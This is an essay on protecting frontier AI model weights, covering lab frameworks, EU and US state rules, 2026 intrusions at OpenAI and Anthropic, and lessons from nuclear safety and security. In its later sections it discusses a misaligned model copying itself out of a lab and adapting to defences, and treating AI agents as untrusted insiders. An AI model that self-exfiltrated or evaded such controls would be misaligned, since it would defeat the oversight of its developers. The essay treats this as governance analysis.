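Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are different from RAND's security levels. The version in force in early 2025 required the ASL-3 security standard for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required the same standard for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Models with greater abilities, such as helping a state's weapons programme, would require ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail.

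Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was supposed to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and states using broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover states that developed new attacks specifically against Anthropic, or the roughly ten private groups with comparable resources. The standard was therefore close to RAND's SL3.

Anthropic mostly checked its own work. Its staff wrote one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The company expected to have outsiders test its defences and audit a sample of them. About once a year, an outside reviewer would also check whether Anthropic had followed the procedures in its policy, which would not establish whether a thief could get the weights. The company would choose and pay these outsiders,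 and none of them could stop a release.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could help with weapons to the degree the policy described, but could no longer rule this out. It reported more than 100 security controls, including two-party control and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. RAND had proposed such limits for SL4, one level higher.

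But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. ASL-3 no longer covered insiders working for a state, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that this could exclude a large share of the technical staff. These employees are also the best placed to steal a model. It is better for a company to describe its defences accurately than to promise what it can't deliver, but Anthropic made the correction only when the standard was about to take effect. The change also made ASL-3 weaker than SL3 on one important point, because RAND expects a lab at SL3 to withstand insiders.

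### From promises to published gaps

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in the third version of the policy. It separated what it would do on its own from what it thought every developer should do. It largely dropped its promise to stop developing more capable models if the required safeguards were not ready, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to careless ones. It cited SL5 as an example of protection that a company probably cannot achieve without help from national security agencies.

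In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of attacks on unknown software flaws, were still "out of scope". Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to do so.

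This admission is unusually frank, and outsiders learned more from it than from most of the earlier promises. But the old policy was supposed to hold up Anthropic's work if its security fell short of the requirement, while the new one lets the company describe the gap and continue.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

The three companies do not agree on how much protection a given danger requires.

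| Framework | Abilities that trigger a security standard | Attackers the standard covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Helping people with basic training to make weapons of mass destruction; automating a junior AI researcher | Criminals, terrorists, most insiders, untargeted state attacks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI | Not specified; a list of controls instead | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
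| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Serious help with weapons or hacking (SL2); greatly speeding up AI research (SL3); automating it (SL4) | Those of the RAND level | The company's own governance bodies |

Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for a model that could seriously help with biological weapons, while Anthropic set a standard close to SL3 for much the same danger. Google DeepMind reserves its strictest protection for models that could automate AI research, presumably because a thief could use one to build other dangerous models. It also warns that its measures will do much less good if other developers don't take similar ones.

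OpenAI's framework lists controls such as encryption, restricted access and regular outside audits. Because it does not say which attackers these controls must stop, an outsider can check whether a control exists but not whether it is strong enough. OpenAI was stricter about "Critical" capabilities, the level above High. It promised to halt development of any model that reached that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI publicly disclosed that it was doing so.

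Tying security to capability spares a lab from heavily protecting a model that no dangerous actor would want. But a lab can often test for a dangerous ability only once the model exists, and by then a thief can already copy it. Multifactor login takes weeks to introduce, so it can wait for a warning sign. Hardware that cannot output the weights takes years, so a lab has to start on it before any warning sign appears.

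### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical equipment it runs on. By default, this covers models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, among others. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

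Each signatory to the code sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The code therefore lets a company decide whether to include the most capable states, though a lab that publicly warns about Chinese espionage would find it hard to claim that it expects no attacks from them.

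The code is more detailed about the weights. A signatory must keep a register of every device that stores them. It must also encrypt the weights and decrypt them only in temporary memory and for legitimate use. It must vet staff who could gain access and regularly review who still needs it. It must use trusted execution environments, the sealed-off parts of processors that Reuel and colleagues described as unfinished technology a year earlier, or provide the same protection another way. The rules on insiders cover human spies as well as misaligned models that might copy themselves out of the lab.

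A developer doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The drafters evidently accepted the argument that stealing a model matters little if an equally good one is free. Frontier labs gain little from the exemption as long as their best models are more capable than any the public can download.

If someone steals weights, a signatory has five days to report the breach to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluation can show what a model can do, but not normally whether an intruder could reach the weights. The Act does not provide for routine security inspections of data centres.

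### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a safety framework if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could write that it aims to stop only amateurs and would comply if it did what it wrote. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

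Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Under the law, stealing weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model and used it quietly for research, this definition would not require the lab to report the theft, so the law would give no warning to the people most likely to be affected by later misuse.

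SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. They can report such a risk to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and the company may not punish them for it. The law might have helped someone in Leopold Aschenbrenner's position, but only if his job and his warning both met its definitions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made companies report the theft or escape of weights if it clearly increased the risk of serious harm, even if no one had been hurt. Amendments agreed with the governor made the law similar to California's, with most of the same definitions, but kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Neither state requires an outside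 audit of a lab's security, so regulators would learn about weak protection mainly from the company, a whistleblower or an accident.

### What reviewers have concluded

In February 2024, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish made an "informed guess" that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. A lab at SL3 should be able to keep out a group like Lapsus$, his example, which was a loosely organised hacking group that included teenagers. In 2022 Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chipmaker Nvidia, mostly by tricking people. Ladish thought the labs could not fully keep such a group out.

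The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US government agencies, had a harsher view. Gladstone had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and thought some leading labs had very poor defences against espionage.

Ladish also argued that self-interest might lead an AI company to reach SL3, and a few companies to reach SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of a company's budget, which few would spend while their competitors did not.

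Almost three years later, the ratings were roughly at the level he had expected commercial motives to produce. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, put frontier companies at about SL3. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' summary the same day, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, the reviews found that both companies were at or just below SL3 and that there was a potential for catastrophic misuse.

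The rating came from two anonymous people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint, but a reviewer without access can overlook a weakness as easily as a defence. Full access also seems unlikely to have raised the rating much, given what Anthropic had written about its own security in August.

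Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can access. These measures could slow their research. She also thinks the government should give them classified threat assessments and expert help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the labs could do a lot more and that someone should make them do it.

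A single security level for a whole company doesn't show where its weaknesses are. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a lab with excellent encryption but a poor insider threat programme falls short of SL3, and so does a lab that is mediocre at everything. The first lab could perhaps fix its problem in months. None of the published accounts breaks down OpenAI's or Anthropic's security in enough detail to show which kind of lab it is.

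### Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 gave outsiders a more direct view. On 23 July, the week OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face incident, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron began breaking into OpenAI. They started at its public help forum, which runs on another company's software. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, explains that a specially made image could exploit a flaw in the way the forum processed uploads and give an attacker control of its server. A separate flaw in OpenAI's login system then opened the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. (Codex is OpenAI's coding tool.)

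Some of those people worked for OpenAI. One employee's Codex account was connected to the company's private code, so the researchers used it to propose a harmless change there, which proved they had got in. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Hacktron as saying it had taken less than 72 hours.

Hacktron did not examine the source code and stopped once it had demonstrated the breach, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). The employees' accounts could also have given access to internal messages and email. No coverage of the incident mentions access to weights. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid the researchers $6,500. Its reward programme covered the login flaw but excluded testing of the forum software, which a real attacker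 would have targeted regardless.

A thief in the same position could have read the code to learn OpenAI's methods or tried to insert a harmful change, which would still have had to pass whatever checks OpenAI applies to new code. The intrusion therefore threatened the integrity of OpenAI's systems and the secrecy of its methods more than the confidentiality of its weights, which is what RAND's levels measure.

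In October the start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet, Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its reward programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed security research standards.

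*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an earlier lapse, in April, when an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The incident was not weight theft, but a company that limits a model's release because the model is dangerous also has to prevent unauthorised use.

The recording device in OpenAI's executive meeting room was a case of suspected insider spying. On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of planting it, and the engineer later pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of anyone accessing its weights. The microphone could have picked up research plans or the names of people worth approaching, but not the weights themselves.

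In each case, people got in through something around the model, such as a forum, a supplier's software, a contractor's access or a meeting room. Nobody publicly tested the innermost defences, so these cases cannot confirm or refute a rating of SL3. They do show that small teams could get well inside both companies within days.

They also show why a rating can go out of date without any change at the lab. According to Bradbury, Hacktron found the image flaw with one version of Claude but couldn't get it to build a reliable attack. Anthropic then released a better version, which built one overnight. If ordinary criminals get tools that only states used to have, a lab has to improve its defences just to stay at SL3. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that its controls must be robust and independent of one another, much as RAND had recommended in 2024.

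### Thefts nobody would notice

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. None of the companies' accounts of the 2026 intrusions includes one either. Townsend reported that US agencies have instead publicly accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, which rules about unauthorised access to weights largely don't cover.

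How reassuring this record is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the record, that someone has stolen a frontier model, and *d* the chance that the public would have learned of such a theft. If nobody has confirmed a theft, the chance that one has happened is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 30%. If the public would learn of 80% of thefts, the clean record lowers the chance to about 8%. If the public would learn of only 10%, the chance stays at about 28%, and the record provides almost no evidence. These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to think *d* is small for state attackers.

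In his 2024 talk, Ladish said that most state attacks never become public. He based this on leaked NSA records, which listed targets that mostly had never appeared in public reports of break-ins. The NSA may be better at hiding than other agencies, and the targets were not AI labs, but a state that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The victim might not know about the theft, or might decide not to disclose it, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the intrusion into its forum. Even a report to the EU's AI Office need not become public.

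The public learned of the Llama and Stable Diffusion leaks quickly because the leakers wanted others to have the models. No further leaks are known among closed models, which is fairly good evidence that no one has posted a frontier model on the internet, but poor evidence about whether spies have stolen one.

The newest secrets may also be too small to be protected by defences that rely on the size of the weights. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and government communications. A thief could take such a discovery without taking the model that made it. A mathematical method can fit in a few pages, so it would get past a limit on outgoing data even more easily than Ding's documents, and SB 53's provisions on weights would not apply to it.

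## How nuclear safety, security and safeguards were separated and joined

Long before AI labs existed, the nuclear industry also assigned the prevention of accidents and attacks to different people, and it has spent much of this century trying to coordinate their work. It divides protection into three fields. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents, such as a reactor overheating after its pumps fail, and limiting the damage if one happens. Nuclear security means preventing theft, sabotage and other deliberate harm. Safeguards are checks that a government is not secretly diverting material from civilian plants to make weapons.

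The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, works on nuclear safety, security and safeguards. In the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), usually called INSAG-24, an expert group examined how safety and security help and hinder each other.

### Different dangers and different professions

Safety engineers worry about earthquakes, burst pipes and workers who open the wrong valve, while security staff worry about saboteurs who deliberately try to get past the plant's defences. The two fields therefore measure risk differently. Safety engineers can learn from maintenance records roughly how often a pump fails, and combine such figures to estimate the chance of a serious accident. There are no comparable figures for saboteurs, who choose their moment and look for a weak point, so security staff mostly start from a description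 of an attack and ask whether the plant would withstand it.

Safeguards inspectors check whether the government itself is diverting nuclear material. The government may own the plant, employ the guards and write the rules, so a fence that keeps out thieves won't stop it from removing plutonium.

| | Safety | Security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Accidents | Thieves and saboteurs, including staff | A government that wants weapons |
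| Typical staff | Engineers and plant operators | People from the police or armed forces | International inspectors |
| Who checks | National regulators | National regulators and other state bodies | The IAEA |
| Information | Widely shared | Need-to-know | Reported to the IAEA, mostly in confidence |

Security also depends more on the state than safety does. A plant operator can find a worn pipe without help, but it doesn't have the intelligence services' information about terrorist groups. Governments therefore usually set a "design basis threat", which specifies the attackers a plant must be able to resist. If a stronger group attacks, the police or the army have to help.

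The professions differ most in how they handle disclosure. When a valve fails at one plant, safety staff want every plant with the same valve to hear about it, but security staff who learn of a gap in the fence tell as few people as possible.

### How the rules came about

Safeguards came first. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) recounts that in November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share atomic knowledge if governments could devise acceptable, reciprocal safeguards. Governments approved the IAEA's statute on 23 October 1956. It took effect on 29 July 1957 and let the agency apply safeguards and set safety standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, while the safety standards remained largely advisory.

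Security developed more slowly. According to the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, the agency prepared a booklet of recommendations on guarding nuclear material in June 1972. A revised version appeared in 1975 as INFCIRC/225, the name specialists still use. According to a paper published by DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, these recommendations are binding only where certain bilateral agreements require them.

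Governments then adopted a binding convention on physical protection in 1979. It opened for signature on 3 March 1980 and entered into force on 8 February 1987. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, says the convention covers peaceful nuclear material in international transport. Each country still largely decided how to guard its own reactors.

The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe and made reactor safety an international concern. That year governments agreed two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on providing help after it. They added a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994 and another on spent fuel and radioactive waste in 1997. INSAG-24 lists the two 1986 conventions under security as well as safety, presumably because neighbouring countries need the warning whether a release is accidental or deliberate.

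The attacks of September 2001 gave security work a similar push. The IAEA's board received a plan for it in March 2002. That year the agency moved its physical protection office out of the Department of Safeguards and renamed it the Office of Nuclear Security, according to a speech in Scoop's *Goals and Challenges of the IAEA Nuclear Program*. Funding was less certain, because the plan relied on voluntary contributions. In September 2005 the board chose to continue this arrangement "without targets" (IAEA, 2005).

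In July 2005 governments also amended the physical protection convention. The amendment covers nuclear facilities and material in domestic use, storage and transport (UN Office on Drugs and Crime [UNODC], 2016). It took effect only on 8 May 2016, almost 11 years later.

Argüello (2025) counts 138 countries that have joined the amendment, which is binding on them. Argüello's claim in *Safety is not Enough* that governments have never achieved a binding convention on nuclear security is therefore too strong, although the amendment leaves enforcement to those countries. The IAEA sends security experts only to countries that invite them, whereas safeguards inspections are compulsory under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

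### The "3S" initiative

Governments formally joined the three fields in July 2008, when leaders of the G8 group of large economies met at Toyako in Japan and called safeguards, safety and security, or "3S", fundamental principles for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Japan proposed an initiative to put these principles into practice, set out in the G8's *International Initiative on 3S-Based Nuclear Energy Infrastructure* (2008), dated 8 July. According to slides by JAEA (2011), Japan's atomic energy research agency, one aim was to help developing countries that were introducing nuclear power. These countries had no separate departments to protect, so they could plan for all three from the start.

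The follow-up was modest. According to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, Japan suggested in December 2008 that reports be voluntary for the first two years. The IAEA's member states also called for better coordination that year, but in a resolution on safety, and they passed a separate resolution on nuclear terrorism.

INSAG-24 followed in August 2010 and covered only safety and security. It said safeguards also needed integrating, but found that at power plants they seldom interfere with safety as security does. An inspector's seal or camera may help reveal a theft but does not prevent it. Safety and security often conflict, for example when a door must open quickly for staff but keep intruders out.

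### A locked door

Barriers that delay intruders can also delay a fire brigade or trap workers. Suppose a plant is considering a heavy locked door in front of its emergency pumps. In this invented example, the chance of an emergency in which staff must reach the pumps quickly is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the lock would slow them enough to turn 1 in 100 of these emergencies into a radioactive release. The lock would therefore add 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, to the yearly risk of a release.

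Let *a* be the yearly chance that attackers try to reach the pumps, and say the lock cuts their chance of causing a release from 50% to 10%. The door then makes the public safer if

0.4*a* > 0.00001,

which means an attack at least once in 40,000 years. At one attack in 10,000 years, the door prevents four times as much risk as it adds. At one in 100,000, it does more harm than good.

INSAG-24 recommends resolving unavoidable conflicts in this spirit, by minimising the overall risk to the public. But the plant's engineers can estimate only the first risk from their records. They need the government's help to estimate *a*, and even the government can only guess. If safety and security staff decide separately, each group will consider only half of the calculation.

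Often a better design removes much of the conflict. For example, a door can stay locked from the outside but open freely from the inside, setting off an alarm. Workers can then get out, but someone must be ready with a key to let firefighters in. An accomplice inside could also open the door for an attacker. Electronic locks also help with safety, because their records can show whether everyone has left the building.

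### A dangerous lesson and a useful wall

Some information is useful to both engineers and saboteurs. For example, engineers produce a probabilistic safety analysis, which identifies the combinations of failures that could release radioactive material and estimates how likely each one is. Suppose the analysis shows that losing two particular cables would disable all the cooling. Other plants with the same design need to know this, but an attacker could also use it to decide which cables to cut.

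INSAG-24 advises sharing most safety information and keeping most security information secret, with exceptions to both. Detailed safety analyses of this kind should stay confidential, while the public should be told about security in general terms. In the cable example, the operator could privately warn similar plants, then tell the public about the fault once those plants had fixed it. Someone who understands both safety and security has to decide what to leave out.

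Other measures serve both safety and security without any such compromise. The steel and concrete containment around a reactor keeps radioactive material in after an accident and makes the reactor harder for attackers to reach. Engineers install backup equipment in case one set fails, which also means that a saboteur has to disable several sets. Systems that work without human action prevent mistakes and are harder to tamper with.

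A good safety measure may provide less security than it appears to. A backup pump in the same room protects against a worn bearing in the first pump, but an explosion could disable both. High radiation keeps workers away from some equipment, but INSAG-24 warns that it may not deter terrorists who are prepared to die.

### What changed in practice

INSAG-24 recommended that a single chain of management at each plant take responsibility for both safety and security, and that experts from both fields review changes to the plant's design or procedures. It did not propose merging the two professions. If maintenance staff want to cut the power to a corridor, for example, someone should check whether this will also switch off the security cameras. Safety engineers should tell security staff which equipment matters most. Outside forces should consult the operator before acting on the site, except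 in emergencies that leave no time to do so, which the plan should identify in advance. Safety and security staff should practise together, for instance by rehearsing an attack in which intruders try to cause an accident.

Many countries already had one regulator for both fields. INSAG-24 noted the advantages but accepted separate regulators if they consulted each other.

Coordination between safety and security continued to spread. In April 2017 WENRA, an association of western European nuclear regulators, decided to set up a task force of safety and security experts, and the European association of security regulators endorsed the task force's report. The IAEA had traditionally published its reports on the two subjects separately, according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*. In 2023 its advisory groups on safety and security published the first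 report in a joint series (IAEA, 2023). When the IAEA (2024) proposed a sixth revision of INFCIRC/225, its main guidance on physical protection, it listed five committees on safety and emergency preparedness as reviewers, alongside the one on security.

These are changes in procedure, and it is much harder to establish that they prevented a release or a theft. INSAG-24 supports its advice with reasoning and examples, and does not compare plants that had joint management with plants that didn't. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious accidents and attacks are rare, and plants changed for other reasons after September 2001 and the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Exercises could provide better evidence, for example by measuring how long a fire crew takes to get through the security barriers. INSAG-24 suggested that plants might need indicators of how well they were doing on safety and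 security.

The case for coordination therefore rests mainly on the conflicts themselves. Firefighters' need to get through the door, for example, is clear without a large study. Kim and Kang, who proposed a combined approach called "safety-security", likewise recommended specific improvements, such as better-protected emergency power and control rooms.

### Material that can't go missing

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for help with AI, and found that most of those discussing an "IAEA for AI" also stressed the limits of the IAEA model. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it shows which nuclear methods would fail for AI.

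Argüello compares weights to the fissile core of a bomb. Bomb designs have been available for decades, so the hard part is getting enough uranium or plutonium. But Argüello also points out that anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them, and this defeats the basic method of safeguards, which is accounting. Inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

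If a store starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find 82, 8 kilograms are missing, about the amount the IAEA assumes a first bomb would need.

A lab could keep the same accounts for its weights. If it starts with five copies, makes two more and deletes one, it has six. If a thief then copies one of them, the lab still has six, so nothing is missing. The EU's code of practice requires a register of storage devices, which helps a lab guard the copies it knows about but cannot reveal one made by a thief. The lab has to detect the act of copying, for instance by monitoring what leaves its network.

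Nuclear programmes are also conspicuous. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb* that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border.

The chips that train AI models resemble uranium more closely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they are expensive, countable and made through a concentrated supply chain, but they aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't find them. According to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, checking compliance with AI treaties might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. Such checks could reveal a large training run, but they would do less about stolen weights, because a thief doesn't need to train the model.

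### An agency for AI

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), critics of an IAEA for AI mainly object that governments don't agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. The paper answers that independent tests of models could provide evidence about the danger, that inspectors could monitor training runs much as they monitor uranium enrichment, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable.

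The last answer depends on what one expects an inspectorate to do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the IAEA highly at checking and reporting, but lower at getting violations corrected. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach, years after the violations. A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

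The paper also finds a weakness in the second answer. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability and can't show that it lacks one. Inspectors could monitor the training run to learn how much computing power a lab used, but that is poor evidence of what the model can do.

This objection applies less to inspecting weight security. An inspector could examine a lab's access lists and try to break into its network without knowing everything the model can do. But the IAEA does not do this kind of work for the nuclear industry. According to the same paper, international authority covers verification, while each country handles physical protection. A faithful copy of the nuclear system would therefore leave inspecting weight security to national regulators.

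A safeguards system for AI would also have to deal mainly with companies. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Argüello objects on political grounds to copying nuclear safeguards, which treat the five recognised nuclear powers differently from other countries. A similar system for AI might protect the leading countries' advantage, and other countries would have little reason to accept it.

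### A hazard that can act

The nuclear professions were built on a distinction between accidents, which safety deals with, and deliberate acts, which security deals with. This distinction breaks down for an AI agent because, unlike plutonium, it might try to escape. If a misaligned model copies itself out of a lab, that is an accident because nobody meant it to happen, but the model can change its plan when a defence stops it, as a human intruder would.

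*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) argues for keeping the two fields distinct, with safety covering unintended failures and security covering deliberate attacks. This distinction usually helps in choosing methods, but it doesn't settle who should deal with an escaping model. Argüello also wants to distinguish the fields, but thinks they are more entangled in AI than in nuclear governance and that nobody can manage them separately.

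Google DeepMind's agenda already treats such a model as an untrusted insider, so a dishonest employee may be a closer precedent than a reactor. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, suggest applying what security staff know about human insiders to AI systems. They found the same kind of separation between specialists in human insiders and AI experts, with each group mostly not thinking about the other's subject.

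One proposal is to describe human and AI insiders by the same characteristics, including how much access they have, how well they hide their actions, whether an outsider directs them and when they turn harmful. Most known human insiders began their harmful activity after joining, so vetting them when they joined would not have been enough. An AI system can also behave differently after its initial tests, for example because it has new tools or someone has tampered with it.

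Martin and Mercer are cautious about how far the likeness goes. A language model may mislead people without intending to, at least in the human sense. But when deciding what an agent may open or copy, its access matters more than its intentions.

### What AI labs could borrow

A government could set a design basis threat for AI labs, as it does for nuclear power plants, because the approach does not depend on any special property of uranium. Labs would have to resist this minimum threat, and the government would accept responsibility for helping against stronger attackers. At present, labs' safety frameworks and the EU's code largely let companies choose which attackers to resist, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers lack the classified threat intelligence available to governments. With a government-set minimum, companies might still disagree about the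 cost, but they would no longer each have to guess what foreign intelligence services can do.

Joint review of safety and security also applies to AI labs. Before a lab isolates a model's weights, it could ask how safety researchers will test the model or stop it in an emergency. When an outside group needs access for testing, the lab could first ask what an impostor in that group could take. A security repair may also destroy evidence that safety researchers need, as OpenAI's repair in July 2026 did when it wiped its agents' message board. Somebody with authority over both the safety and security teams has to settle such conflicts, whichever team reports to whom.

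Labs could also follow the nuclear rule on information. They could tell one another how an AI agent escaped or how an intruder got in, but share the details of any unfixed vulnerability only with the people who have to fix it.

Rival labs might also share some of their security technology. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons with codes, with the Soviet Union. A lab likewise benefits if its rivals can keep their model weights from terrorists. But another study in Hatz's review, of American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China, found that sharing complex safety technology takes much trust, because each side may have to reveal sensitive information. A lab could describe a better login system quite freely, but explaining how it protects a running model might reveal much more about the model to a rival.

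Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it at the end. The key ideas would probably leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory.

AI labs also change faster than nuclear plants. A plant runs for decades, so its operators can spend months discussing a change to a door. A lab may change its models and software every week, so a months-long joint review would delay the work or come too late to affect it. Labs would need quick reviews for routine changes and longer ones for rare decisions, such as moving a new model's weights to another data centre.

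## A sensible division of labour or a dependency without an owner

A nuclear plant's operator has to guard the plant, and a regulator checks that it does. Alignment researchers left the protection of models to other people, but nobody had given those people a comparable duty. Whether the researchers were right depends on what AI companies had reason to pay for, how much protection anyone could have achieved, and whether protection is as valuable as its advocates think.

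### The case for leaving security to others

Specialists rely on each other's work. A surgeon needs the hospital's backup generator but doesn't have to know how to repair it. Alignment researchers could say the same about information security. There were few of them, they worked on problems hardly anyone else was studying, and most would have needed years of retraining before they could hinder a competent attacker. Security already had experienced engineers, tested products and a huge market. In the 80,000 Hours collection, Holden Karnofsky calls it a relatively mature field, so people can learn it elsewhere and apply it to AI.

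Companies also have a decent record of paying for security. In his 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish asked who in the audience had noticed malware or a break-in on their computer in the past year, and very few people raised their hands. He thought that about half would have done so in 2000. Microsoft, Google, Apple and others had made their products much harder to attack since then, without prompting from alignment researchers. A lab that has spent heavily on training a model has an obvious reason to protect it.

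Ladish also said that weight security, unlike alignment, needs no new fundamental science. Experts already know how to write secure code and build secure hardware, and they mostly need to apply this knowledge to a very complicated set of systems. He did expect some new engineering. For example, many phones contain a separate security chip that keeps its secrets even if an attacker takes over the rest of the phone, and a data centre could use something similar for weights. If he is right, scientists have little to discover here, and a small field of them could reasonably work on something else.

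Ladish himself drew the opposite conclusion, calling weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety and urging his audience to work on it. Even a problem that needs no new science can go unsolved for years if nobody funds the work.

The security profession also has gaps in its experience with AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards say too little about checkpoints, the copies of a model that a training program saves so that it can resume after a fault. A thief could carry away any of these copies. Monitoring tools designed for an office network may not cope with the amount of data that moves through an AI cluster, and isolating a suspicious machine may waste a lot of expensive computing time. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was still a first public draft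 in July 2026. Even excellent security engineers hired by a lab in 2023 had no finished standard for what they had to protect.

### What companies have reason to pay for

A lab has good commercial reasons to keep out criminals who might sell its model or post it online, but less reason to worry about a foreign intelligence service that copies the model, tells nobody and takes none of its customers. Nevo calls the harm such theft does to outsiders an externality.

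Ladish guessed that the highest level of security would cost about a third of a lab's budget, though he said the guess was not well calibrated. In an invented example, a lab that spends $30 billion a year would spend $10 billion of it on security and cut the yearly chance of a theft by 30 percentage points. The company would break even only if a theft cost it about $33 billion (10 / 0.3), but a theft that it never notices may cost it almost nothing for years.

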